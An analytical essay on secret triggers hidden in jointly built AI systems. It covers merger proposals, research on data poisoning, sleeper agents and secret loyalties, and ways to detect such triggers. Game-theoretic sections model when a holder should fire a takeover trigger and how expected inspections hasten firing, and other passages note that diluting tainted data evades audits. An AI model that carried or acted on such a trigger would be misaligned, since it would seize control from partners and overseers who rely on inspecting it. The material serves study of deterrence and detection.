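# The strategic value of a secret trigger in a jointly built AI

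## Joint AIs and secret triggers

A joint AI is an AI system that two or more rivals, which may be companies, states, or AI agents, build together and give resources or authority. A merger is their agreement to build the joint AI and transfer control to it instead of competing. A secret trigger is an input or condition, known to only one party, that makes the joint AI act for that party. The holder is the party with the trigger, the partner is the other party, and firing the trigger means using it.

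The idea of merging AIs comes from mailing lists and forums of the late 2000s, where programmers and decision theorists argued about how advanced AIs might deal with one another. Hidden behaviour in AI models is studied separately, in computer security. Very little published work covers both, so any estimate of what a secret trigger in a joint AI is worth has to draw on neighbouring fields, especially bargaining theory.

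### Why rivals might build one AI

Two rivals in a race waste resources by paying twice for the same research and spending more on guarding against each other, and they may end up in a conflict that destroys part of the prize. If a fight would destroy an amount X, even a side that is certain to win does better by conceding anything less than X than by fighting. So there is nearly always some settlement that both sides should prefer, but it is hard to make it hold.

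Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a post to a mailing list about advanced AI, compared two ways for corporations to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, the expense of getting managers and staff to serve the owners. Dai thought AIs could avoid agency costs. Two AIs could design a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then give it all their information and assets. Each would only need to check, while the new AI was being built, that it would pursue the agreed mixture. Dai expected this to be much easier than verifying what program an existing AI runs, and suggested that whole societies of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

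Trust in this scheme depends entirely on a single inspection. If the inspection is sound, the parties can't cheat each other afterwards because they no longer have the means to do so. But they also no longer have the means to correct anything the inspection missed.

For human developers the case is similar but weaker. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article from around 2021, begins with the concern that separately trained AIs could disagree about which offers are fair or which threats are bluffs, and so fight when both would have preferred a deal. Developers could prevent this by making their systems compatible or by building one system together. A single system removes the need for bargaining between AIs, ends the race between the participants, and is harder to back out of. There are also more ordinary motives, such as sharing costs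 that no party wants to bear alone, as European countries did with CERN and the Concorde.

However, getting two organisations to run one project takes work. Compatible but separate systems need much less governing, since neither side gains by departing from the agreed standard. The article's author leaned weakly towards expecting separate systems for this reason, and knew of no real case in which rivals had built a single system to solve a coordination problem. The author thought a small number of private developers might be an exception if they grasped how much is at stake.

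As of December 2026, there is no public sign that any two of the leading developers have trained a frontier model together, but there are proposals for joint development. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sketched a "CERN for AI" in which a growing coalition of companies and countries would design secure chips and data centres, speed up safety research, and agree on a plan for taking AI well past human level. This would involve much less than two rivals handing everything they have to one machine, but the members would face a milder form of the same problem, because each would depend on a system that the others helped make.

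### Secure joint construction

In 2009 Dai described how the merger could work, using a technique he called secure joint construction. He adapted it from a proposal by Tim Freeman, another participant in these discussions, for how an AI could prove which program it runs. In Freeman's proposal, the AI has itself rebuilt from scratch while the other AI watches, hands its resources to the new version, and shuts down. Dai noticed that a small change turns this proof into a merger. The two AIs agree on the new machine's program, then both hand over their resources to it and shut down. This replaces a court that enforces contracts, so the AIs need no third party they both trust. It doesn't help them reach an agreement, and Dai was explicit that he wanted to eliminate courts and was leaving bargaining as a separate problem.

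When asked for something more rigorous, Dai offered a small game. A construction service takes a program from each player and builds one machine for every distinct program it receives. Each player may then give its resources to a machine, which makes that player's moves from then on. The machines, along with any players who kept their resources, play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Dai's intended equilibrium, all players submit the same program and hand over their resources. The program cooperates if every player has done this and defects otherwise, so a player who keeps its resources ends up in mutual defection.

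The discussion later produced a more general result. If the players can also use lotteries, a merger of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least its security value on average. A player's security value is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Such a merger can therefore enforce a wide range of bargains, including quite lopsided ones.

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who had worked through the idea with Dai, described the procedure in four steps:

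1. The AIs bargain over a design for the joint AI, using any means of communication.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They transfer all their resources to it gradually.
4. Both original AIs shut down, and the joint AI pursues their combined goals.

Slepnev argued that neither AI has to prove its rationality to the other, because they can design the process so that any deviation helps the opposing side. Dai had suggested one such arrangement for the transfer, under which neither AI loses by going ahead. If B fails to hand over its resources, the joint AI acts exactly as A would, and if A fails, it acts exactly as B would. It carries out the bargain only if both hand over their resources.

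Slepnev's sceptical correspondent still thought the simultaneous shutdown was open to defection. He said that in his experience of business, almost every deal involves some cheating, and the cheating is new each time.

A secret trigger fits that description well. Dai's safeguard works against a party that keeps resources back, but the holder of a trigger wants the full transfer to go through, including its own share, because the trigger is worth most once the joint AI controls everything. The holder cheats in the second step and uses the trigger after the fourth, when its partner has no independent means of resisting. Moving the resources gradually doesn't help much if the joint AI behaves perfectly until the last of them arrives. The partner's protection depends almost entirely on how well the two parties jointly monitor construction.

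Dai acknowledged that he was assuming the necessary technology would exist. That assumption was easier to accept for the kind of AI that participants in the 2009 discussion had in mind, whose source code two parties could read and agree on. The behaviour of today's models comes from billions of learned numbers, and the parties could watch every stage of a model's construction without understanding the result.

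### What counts as a secret trigger

A party can openly hold special power over a joint AI. For example, the merger agreement might allow one side, or each side, to switch the AI off. Developers who worry about safety want a similar power over their own systems. An AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works is called corrigible.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai pointed out that an AI that its makers can shut down, together with its successors, may be unable to merge with an AI that is not corrigible, or not corrigible in the same way. He raised this as a concern about safety methods in general, because a method that rules out merging is a serious handicap if merging is a large competitive advantage. He gave no proof and asked readers whether they agreed, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. If the makers of a corrigible AI keep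 their switch after it merges with another AI, they can stop a machine that now holds the other AI's resources as well, and the other AI has no reason to accept that without something in return. A switch that works only when both sides consent might satisfy two human developers, but it is less clear what it would offer an AI that answers to nobody.

All of this depends on B knowing about the switch, because B can then refuse the merger, ask for a switch of its own, or demand a larger share as compensation. If the trigger is secret, B does none of these things, and a merger that an open shutdown right might have blocked goes ahead on terms that don't account for the holder's extra power. A developer who must give up its shutdown right to merge will therefore be tempted to keep one in secret, perhaps more out of caution than greed.

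For that reason, it helps to distinguish two kinds of trigger. A takeover trigger gives its holder control of the joint AI, while a disabling trigger only stops or ruins it for everyone, including the holder. The cautious developer wants a disabling trigger. The partner may see little difference, since in either case the other party has hidden a way to override the agreement.

The nearest established concept is the secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), use the term for a model that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without the knowledge of operators, auditors and users. Proofs of concept already exist in open-weight models, which anyone can download. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, their summary of the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose. In July 2025,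 xAI's Grok 4 was found to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and the company described this as unintended. If so, it falls outside the definition, however similar the effect.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two axes, activation breadth and the breadth of the action space. At the narrow end of activation breadth, the loyalty stays dormant until a particular password or signal appears. At the broad end, the model evaluates every interaction as a possible opportunity to help its principal. A model with the narrowest action space takes one action specified in advance, while a model at the broad end judges for itself what would best serve the principal.

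A secret trigger, in the sense that matters for mergers, is at the narrow end of the first axis. The two kinds of trigger differ on the second axis. A disabling trigger needs only one fixed action, which is to stop, but a takeover trigger probably needs much more breadth, because nobody can specify in advance every step a powerful AI would take to gain control in circumstances that don't exist yet. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes the same distinction in terms of computer security. In a standard backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour during training, whereas in a secret loyalty the attacker supplies a goal, such as advancing a certain party's interests, and the model works out what to do. Loyalties that wait for a password fall in between, because they have a hidden pattern that an inspector might find but pursue a goal once active.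 A takeover trigger is a loyalty of this kind, with one of the joint AI's builders as the principal.

Activation breadth also determines who controls the timing. A joint AI with a broad, always-active loyalty helps its principal whenever it sees a good chance, and the principal may not know when that will be. The holder of a trigger can choose when to fire it, never fire it, tell the partner that it exists, or offer to give it up. Threats and promises need this control, since a party can hardly promise restraint if the AI decides for itself when to act. A trigger therefore has strategic uses that a permanent loyalty mostly lacks, even if the loyalty would do more damage.

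### An example in numbers

Suppose two equally strong rivals can build a joint AI worth 100. They agree to split it evenly, so each expects 50. Each side's outside option, which is what it gets without a merger, is worth 35. For example, competing might destroy 30 of the 100 and leave each side an even chance at the remaining 70.

One rival, the holder, has hidden a takeover trigger in the joint AI. If the holder fires the trigger and it works, the holder gets everything. If it fails, the holder ends up with 10 and the partner with 35.

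| What happens | Holder | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Merger, and the holder never fires | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The holder fires and the trigger works | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The holder fires and the trigger fails | 10 | 35 | 45 |

The numbers are illustrative and show how much each party values each outcome. Nobody has measured such values. The numbers already account for each party's attitude to risk, so a certain 50 is as good as an even chance of 100 or 0.

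The outside options limit what the two can agree on. Any split that gives each side at least 35 beats competing, so the holder's share could be anywhere from 35 to 65. The split is even only because the two are equally strong. A rival with a better outside option or a known weapon could ask for more. Slepnev remarked that if one AI had a button that could destroy half of what the other valued, the merged AI would give more weight to the first AI's goals, and nobody would have to press the button.

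Building the even split into a machine takes some care. Suppose the joint AI maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' payoffs, as Dai first proposed, and divides something as simple as money. With equal weights, every division adds up to 100, so the AI has no reason to prefer any of them. With even slightly unequal weights, it gives everything to the favoured side. Slepnev proposed that the parties bargain over a lottery and let the draw set the weights. A fair coin then gives each party 50 on average. The parties could also write the division directly into the design, and the example works the same way in either case.

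Two of the payoffs are questionable. The total stays at 100 after a successful firing, but a takeover would probably waste some of that value and leave the holder with less. The partner's 35 after a failed firing is more doubtful, because it assumes that the partner can recover what it put in and carry on as though the merger had never happened. That is plausible early in the transfer. After Slepnev's fourth step, however, the partner's own AI has shut down and its resources are inside a joint AI that has just been attacked. The 35 would then have to come from the joint AI, perhaps as compensation at the holder's expense.

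The holder's 10 reflects that penalty and the loss of any further cooperation. The holder ends up 25 worse off than if it had never merged and 40 worse off than if it had left the trigger alone. Success would have brought it 50 more than its honest share.

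## Whether the trigger will work when it is needed

The example leaves out how likely the trigger is to work. Reliability, r, is the chance that firing the trigger gives its holder control. Persistence, P, is the chance that an unused trigger still works one period later. If P is constant, the chance that the trigger still works after n periods is P to the power n, so a trigger with a persistence of 0.9 a year has about a 48% chance of still working after seven years.

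Nobody has measured r or P for a joint AI. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give a language model a hidden behaviour and then try to find or remove it. They usually measure activation, which is how often the behaviour appears when the trigger is present. Activation is only part of r, because an AI that responds to the trigger must still take control despite any resistance from the partner. If the AI responds to the trigger 70% of the time and prevails in 80% of those cases, r is 0.56.

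### How well hidden behaviour takes hold

Creating a simple hidden behaviour takes very little corrupted data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine what a model does). They mixed a few corrupted documents into the training text to make the models write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A joint AI's builders therefore can't rely on a large training set to dilute the effect of corrupted documents that one of them has added.

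A disabling trigger does roughly what writing gibberish does. A takeover trigger has to do much more, and this seems to make it somewhat less reliable. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models encouraged users to take extreme actions that would help the politician, but only when the user already held extreme views of that kind. After training on about 60,000 conversations, models of all three sizes acted on the loyalty in roughly 70% of test conversations. A backdoor that gives a fixed reply to a fixed phrase worked 100% of the time after training on fewer than 1,000 examples.

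### Surviving further training

A joint AI would probably keep learning after the merger, and each round of training could weaken the trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued training a model on clean text, its hidden tendency to switch from English to German slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how they had introduced it, and they couldn't explain why.

Safety training is a more deliberate attempt to remove bad behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that hidden behaviour can survive it. Their models, often called sleeper agents, behaved helpfully until something in the context, such as the current year, triggered the bad behaviour. Training the models on situations meant to provoke that behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely instead of dropping the behaviour. Larger models were more likely to retain the hidden behaviour.

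Later work is less reassuring for the holder, because it suggests that a defender can often remove a trigger without knowing what it is. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on models that could use software tools and had hidden behaviours such as transferring money and deleting files. The defender adds a second trigger to the model, then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown trigger too. Across 115 experiments, adding the second trigger erased about 56% of the originals. Another 15% survived intact and 10% survived in part. In the remaining 19%, the original trigger now set off the defender's chosen action. Training away the defender's trigger then removed almost all the survivors.

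A suspicious partner might therefore remove the trigger from a joint AI without finding it. If both parties secretly add triggers, the later one could accidentally destroy the earlier one or redirect it, so that the AI serves the second party when the first uses its trigger.

However, these were simple behaviours in a model of 8 billion parameters, and other researchers have worked on backdoors designed to persist. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, leaves open whether a defender who trains the model last can remove a password-triggered loyalty without knowing the password.

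Replacing the AI may be a bigger threat to the trigger than retraining it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that the model someone compromises today probably won't be the one in use when the stakes are highest, so a loyalty has to pass to its successors. If a joint AI redesigns itself every year, it has to pass the trigger on every year. To do that, it has to interfere with its successor's training, which a careful partner would be watching.

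### Discovery by the partner

The partner can question the finished model, examine its internals, or check the data that went into it. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning their loyal models. They found nothing when the auditor knew only that secret loyalties exist, or when the auditor also knew what condition activated the loyalty. Once the auditor knew the principal, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of replies from one model.

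A partner in a merger starts with that advantage, because the obvious suspect is the other builder. The 17% is five replies out of thirty, so an auditor who kept asking would probably see something odd. But when Lamerton and Roger diluted the tainted training data with ordinary conversations, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than one reply out of thirty.

The partner should also have the model's weights (its full set of parameters), which an outside customer usually lacks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses the weights to reconstruct likely triggers. Backdoored models tend to leak fragments of the data used to create the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar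 (2026) recovered part of a trigger phrase from the weights without running the model.

Microsoft's scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response and has more difficulty with those that produce open-ended behaviour, which a takeover would require. A disabling trigger may therefore be easier to find as well as easier to make.

The partner may also be able to find a trigger without setting it off. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close in meaning to a model's trigger, none of which activated it. A partner who did this could remove the trigger without telling the holder, who would go on relying on it.

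Checking the training data showed some promise when Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate samples of it for how worrying they seemed. When one example in eight was tainted, five of the seven highest-rated samples were tainted. When about one in thirty-two was tainted, one of the three highest-rated samples was, which might still be enough to start an investigation.

But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that data which looks harmless on its own can become harmful in combination. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 tainted examples that contained no visible sign of the hidden behaviour, and the behaviour never appeared. When they added 100,000 similar clean examples, the trigger produced the behaviour 72% of the time. Unrelated clean data had no such effect in this experiment. For a more harmful behaviour, the rise was smaller, from about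 7% to 16%.

This is a particular problem for a jointly built AI. Each party would naturally inspect what the other contributes, but the partner could test the holder's data by itself, find nothing, and then supply the clean data that makes the trigger work. The parties would have to test the combined data as well as each contribution. The holder also has a problem, because the strength of its trigger may depend on data that someone else chooses.

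*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to prefer watching a model being built over inspecting the finished model. It describes a game in which an attacker alters a model and a defender, given the model and one input, must judge whether that input is the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power can win. Under realistic computing limits, the attacker can win by using cryptography with a secret key, although a defender who knew the key could still detect the trigger. Hilton concluded that seeing how a model was made could help where studying the finished model fails. Dai's plan for joint construction lets both parties see how the model is made, which could help if they can interpret what they see.

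### Losing the trigger to someone else

Anyone who learns the trigger can use it or give it away. Suppose ten people at a company know about the trigger, and each has a 2% chance per year of telling the partner. The chance that all ten stay quiet is about 82% after one year and 36% after five. Real people don't leak independently or at a constant rate. For example, if a company starts to treat its staff badly, several of them may talk at once.

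How useful the trigger is to a defector depends on what it makes the AI do. Forethought distinguishes a password that makes a model pursue a particular actor's goals from one that makes it obey whatever instructions follow. A defector who steals the first kind gains little directly, because the AI still serves the original principal, but could sell the secret to the partner. The second kind makes the AI obey anyone who has the password. It also lets the holder decide later what to ask for, but the risk of theft is greater.

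Someone can also take over a hidden mechanism without learning the original secret. The best-known case involves Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, which disclosed in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. The firewalls encrypted traffic using random numbers from Dual EC, a generator promoted by the US National Security Agency. Anyone who knows a secret key related to Dual EC's constants can predict its output and read the traffic.

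Juniper had not used the standard constants. *Juniper* (2015), a post on the security blog ImperialViolet, compared this to using a backdoored generator but changing the locks. In 2012 an unknown party changed the constants again. According to *On Juniper backdoor* (2015), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the intruder made no major changes to the encryption code and altered only parameters, which let the intruder use the existing backdoor. The change went undisclosed for about three years. Anyone who had held a key to the previous constants would have lost access when they changed, without any notice.

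A language model's hidden behaviour can be set off by more than the exact trigger. Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work, and in some models a single fragment is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger can also work. A trigger may not even be necessary. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers studied models with a hidden language-switching behaviour and found internal features that could produce the switch directly. An intruder with access to a joint AI's internals might therefore use the hidden behaviour without knowing the holder's trigger.

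### The joint AI as an inspector

The joint AI itself may be best placed to find the trigger. It will probably help maintain its own software and design its successors, and its builders could ask it to look for hidden behaviour in itself.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that gets models to describe behaviours they have learned. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had given concerning hidden behaviours and trained not to confess. An AI investigator using the add-on identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool. In a separate test, the method worked better on larger models. Models with 600 million parameters described their behaviour correctly 38% of the time, and models with 14 billion did so 77% of the time. If that trend continues, a secret trigger will be hard to hide in a highly capable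 joint AI.

It may not continue. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tried the same method on eight versions of one model, with scores ranging from zero to perfect. Shenoy and colleagues also found that the method worked less well on behaviours already present in the model from which they developed the add-on, where correct reports fell from about a quarter to a tenth. A trigger that was in the joint AI from the beginning would be one of these harder cases.

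The joint AI could also notice the trigger and decline to act on it. When Huang and colleagues trained models to refuse, the models still recognised the trigger every time but almost never carried out the harmful action. For the holder, this is worse than a trigger that has stopped working, because the AI would know someone had tried to use the trigger and could tell the partner.

### What the holder can know about its own chances

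Most of these experiments used models far smaller and less capable than a frontier joint AI would be, but they still support the claim that a large model can contain a trigger. Souly and colleagues found that larger models were no better protected than smaller ones over the range they tested. At least one case has also occurred outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model. Users could then get past the model's safeguards.

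The evidence on persistence is weaker. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into a product, and they called earlier findings on this inconclusive. Hidden behaviour persisted better in Hubinger's larger models, but the researchers had added it after the main stage of training. This literature provides little evidence about P over several years and several generations of a joint AI.

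There is almost no evidence about how reliable a takeover trigger would be. No experiment has had a model try to seize control from a capable partner that was trying to stop it. A more capable model would presumably be better at carrying out an open-ended goal, but it may also be better at finding and reporting the trigger, so it is unclear whether r rises or falls with capability.

The holder could learn more by rehearsing. It could test the trigger privately on an early copy, but training and the partner's contributions would then change the joint AI and make the result out of date. If it tested the real system, the partner or the AI might record the trigger. If each party keeps a full copy of the finished AI, the holder can check in private whether the trigger still activates. But a cautious partner would not allow such copies, and the holder can't learn from a copy on an isolated machine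 whether the live system would win the struggle for control.

Private tests can also mislead. The diluted models that Lamerton and Roger built showed their loyalty in 56% to 65% of ordinary test conversations. The researchers then let another AI conduct the conversations more freely, and in 60 audits where it knew both the principal and the activating condition, the loyalty appeared three times. Lamerton and Roger suggest that training had made the behaviour especially narrow. A holder who saw only one of these results could think the trigger fairly dependable or nearly useless, depending on which it was. In the numerical example, an error of that size is enough to change whether firing is worth the risk.

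The holder is therefore guessing at r and can't easily improve the guess. The guess also becomes less reliable over time, because the partner can repeat its inspections as often as it likes, with better tools each year.

### When the holder no longer exists

So far, the trigger's holder has been someone who survives the merger and can decide to fire it. That fits two companies or two states, but not the AIs in Dai's and Slepnev's proposals, which hand over everything and shut down. If AI A hides a trigger in the joint AI and then shuts down, someone or something else has to fire it, and it is unclear who benefits.

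A may benefit from the trigger even if A no longer exists when it fires. A company's owners need to be around to enjoy what they take, but an AI whose goals concern the state of the world doesn't, just as a person can leave money to a cause. If the joint AI abandons the agreed compromise and pursues A's goals alone, A has got what it wanted. An AI that values its own continued existence is in a different position, but it would probably not agree to this kind of merger unless it counted the joint AI as its own continuation.

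Firing the trigger is harder, but A could leave a small part of itself running to do it, or tell the trigger to an ally such as the company that built A. Remembering a phrase takes almost no resources, so to rule this out, a partner would have to verify that A had shut down completely and had told nobody. Slepnev's procedure lets each side monitor the construction site but not search anywhere else.

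In principle, the trigger could instead be a condition in the world, such as the completion of the transfer, so that no holder has to supply it. Hubinger's sleeper agents could respond to the year, and Huang and colleagues used places, languages and network addresses as triggers. Forethought similarly points out that a secret loyalty needs nobody after training unless it has a password, which an insider must introduce.

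A condition can replace a living holder only if the joint AI can recognise the right moment by itself and not mistake something else for it. In Lamerton and Roger's main models, the loyalty activated in up to one in forty conversations that resembled the right situation but lacked the essential feature. An AI that meets thousands of such near misses would probably give itself away before the transfer was complete. The partner could also stage the condition in a test, for example by simulating a finished transfer and watching what the AI does.

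Even with a perfect condition, an agent dissolved in the merger can't control the trigger's timing and disclosure as a living holder could. A human developer who learns that the trigger has probably stopped working can leave it alone. The dissolved agent had to decide before the merger, based on what it then believed about r, and it can't take part in later bargaining, so the trigger is useful to it only as a single attempt to take control.

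A human developer's survival also has drawbacks. Its staff can talk, investigators can question them, and the partner can punish the company if the attempt fails. The holder's payoff of 10 after a failed firing assumes that others can punish the holder. If the holder is an agent that has already shut down, the only penalty left would be for the joint AI to give less weight to its goals. This would deter the agent only if it had expected the penalty before the merger.

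## Firing the trigger once to take control

The most direct use of a takeover trigger is to fire it once and keep everything. In the numerical example, the holder receives 50 if it leaves the trigger alone. If it fires, it receives 100 with probability r and 10 with probability 1 − r. Firing therefore pays only if

100r + 10(1 − r) > 50,

which works out at r > 4/9, or about 44%.

So a holder can have good reason to fire a trigger that will probably fail, and the partner bears most of the loss. If r is 4/9, the holder gains nothing on average by firing, but the partner's expected payoff drops from 50 to about 19. Their combined expected payoff is then about 69, slightly less than the 70 they would have had by competing instead of merging.

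### What raises the threshold

Suppose the holder's agreed share is worth A, a successful takeover gives it W, and a failed one leaves it with F. If the takeover succeeds with probability r, firing has a higher expected value than keeping the agreed share only if r > (A − F)/(W − F). The table shows how this threshold changes across versions of the example.

| Change to the example | Firing pays if r is above |
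|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| A takeover wastes value, so success brings 80 instead of 100 | 57% |
| The holder's agreed share is 65 instead of 50 | 61% |
| Failure leaves the holder with −50 instead of 10 | 67% |
| All three changes | 88% |

A larger share gives the holder more to lose. But the partner would reject any split that gave the holder more than 65, so a larger share alone can't raise the threshold above 61%. The partner also doesn't know whether there is a trigger, so it might give up the extra 15 to an honest rival, who would be just as happy to take it.

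Punishment has no such limit, provided somebody can carry it out. A payoff below zero means the holder loses things it never put into the merger, such as its other businesses or its executives' freedom. Once the transfer is complete, the partner has no forces of its own, so a court, an ally or the joint AI would have to punish the holder. Outsiders could also make success less valuable, for example by refusing to trade with a company that had seized control.

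*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 essay, treats deterrence as the realistic goal. Developers don't have to make a secret loyalty impossible to install if they can make it difficult and the consequences severe. This requires both a credible chance of detection and a credible response.

Whether the partner notices an attempt matters even when the trigger doesn't work. The example assumes that every failure leaves the holder 40 worse off, but if training has already erased the trigger, the holder may supply the secret input and see nothing happen. If nobody notices, the holder keeps its 50. In the earlier case where the AI responds 70% of the time and r is 0.56, firing is worth about 60 if the partner notices every failure, and about 72 if it never notices those in which the AI doesn't respond. If those failures always go unnoticed, firing is worthwhile whenever the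 chance of prevailing after the AI responds exceeds 4/9. A partner can therefore discourage firing by making failed attempts easier to notice, for example by keeping records of unusual inputs or training the AI to report them.

The worst result for the holder may be partial success. If the trigger gives it control of some of the joint AI's copies or equipment and the rest resist, the two sides end up fighting inside the system that runs everything they own. Suppose firing has a 50% chance of full control, a 20% chance of an ordinary failure worth 10, and a 30% chance of a damaging struggle that leaves the holder at −40. The expected payoff from firing is then 40, which is less than the holder gets by leaving the trigger alone, even though r is above 4/9. If the struggle were no worse than an ordinary failure, firing would be worth 55.

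### Choosing the moment

The calculation so far treats firing as a single yes-or-no decision, but the holder can also wait. States that stockpile hacking tools have the same choice. Many of these tools use zero-day exploits, which target software flaws that the target doesn't know about. Using one may reveal the flaw, but the target may also find and fix it while the attacker waits.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a simple model of this choice. It has five quantities:

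- The stakes, s, are what the attacker would gain by using the tool now. The attacker knows today's stakes and how likely each level is in future, but not when each will occur.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker uses the tool.
- The discount rate, w, is what a payoff one year from now is worth relative to the same payoff today. A typical value is 0.9.
- Persistence, P, is again the chance that the tool survives a year unused.
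- Stealth, S, is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker does use it.

Let V be the value of having the tool, Pr(s ≥ T) the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold, and G(T) the average gain when they do. If they reach it, the attacker gains G(T) and still has a working tool next year with probability S. If they don't, it gains nothing now and has a working tool with probability P. Therefore

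V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV.

V appears on both sides, and solving for it gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this by setting each year's stakes with the roll of a die. With a threshold of 5, the attacker acts in a third of years and gains 5.5 on average when it does. They first assume that using the tool halves its chance of survival. If persistence is only 0.1, the attacker should act whatever the roll. If persistence is 1, it should wait for a 4 or higher, and the tool is worth 7.69. They then fix persistence at 0.8 and vary stealth. The best threshold is 3 at a stealth of 0.1 but falls to 1 at 0.8, because using the tool no longer makes it more likely to be lost. Raising either persistence or stealth makes a tool more valuable, but higher persistence gives the attacker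 more reason to wait, while higher stealth gives it more reason to act immediately.

A takeover trigger probably has almost no stealth. If it works, the holder doesn't need to fire it again, and if it visibly fails, the partner learns that it exists. *CyGym* (2025), a framework for simulating contests between hackers and defenders, similarly assumes that the defender knows all about a zero-day exploit as soon as the attacker has used it.

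The model can then be applied to the joint AI by setting S to 0 and treating the stakes as the average amount the holder gains by firing instead of leaving the trigger alone. In the example with r at 0.6, this would be 14. Keeping the simpler die and a discount rate of 0.9, the trigger has these values:

| Fire when the stakes are at least | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | **3.50** |
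| 2 | 3.85 | 3.49 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 3.30 |
| 4 | **4.20** | 2.89 |
| 5 | 3.99 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 3.08 | 1.29 |

Firing the trigger gives up the chance to fire it later, which is worth wPV, so the holder should fire whenever today's stakes exceed wPV. For a durable trigger, wPV is about 3.4, so the holder should wait for stakes of 4 or more. For a short-lived trigger, it is only 0.95, which is less than the lowest possible roll, so the holder should fire at once.

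### Why an expected inspection can hasten an attack

Anything that makes the holder expect to lose the trigger lowers the holder's threshold for firing it. Suppose persistence is normally 0.9, but the partner announces an inspection that has an even chance of finding the trigger. Persistence for that year falls to 0.45, and waiting is worth only about 1.7. The holder should then fire on a 2 or higher, so the chance that it fires before the inspection rises from one half to five sixths. Plans to retrain the joint AI or replace it with a new model would have the same effect.

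Axelrod and Iliev reach a similar conclusion about the market in zero-day exploits. When more people search for flaws, someone is more likely to find a given flaw and sell it to the target. Existing exploits are then less likely to stay usable, so their owners use them sooner and at lower stakes. Steadily improving tools for finding hidden behaviour in AI models could put the same pressure on anyone who already has a trigger.

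However, the die never rolls below 1, so firing always gains something. But a real holder with r below 4/9 loses on average by firing, so it would do better to let an inspection remove the trigger than to fire first. Inspections hasten only attacks that were already worth making. They also do less harm if the holder doesn't know when they will happen, or if they happen before the joint AI controls anything worth taking. After the transfer, an inspection announced weeks ahead is the most dangerous kind.

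A holder who never fires the trigger may still be caught, so its honest payoff is below 50. If there is a 25% chance that the partner eventually finds the unused trigger and cuts the holder's payoff to 10, the honest payoff is 40, and the threshold for r falls from 44% to 33%. The prospect of discovery therefore encourages a party that has already planted a trigger to fire it, even though it discourages planting one.

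### When it pays to wait

Axelrod and Iliev find that waiting is most attractive when very high stakes are possible but rare. They suggest replacing the numbers on the die with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With no stealth and a persistence of 0.9, the best policy is to wait for 16 or 32. Even at a persistence of 0.3, the holder should wait if the roll is 1 or 2, whereas with an ordinary die it should fire on any roll. The holder gains nothing by waiting if the stakes never change.

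China's 2010 embargo on rare earths, a group of materials used in electronics and cars, shows the danger of acting too early. China supplied 97% of the world's exports. It stopped exporting rare earths after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, and Japan released him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere so that China couldn't do this again. Axelrod and Iliev count the embargo as a resource with high persistence and very little stealth, and think China would have done better to save it for a more important dispute.

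Good behaviour in ordinary years gives the partner only weak evidence that there is no secret trigger. Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be at any of six levels, and the holder will fire only at the highest. There is a 40% chance that five years will pass without an attempt, even if the trigger works throughout.

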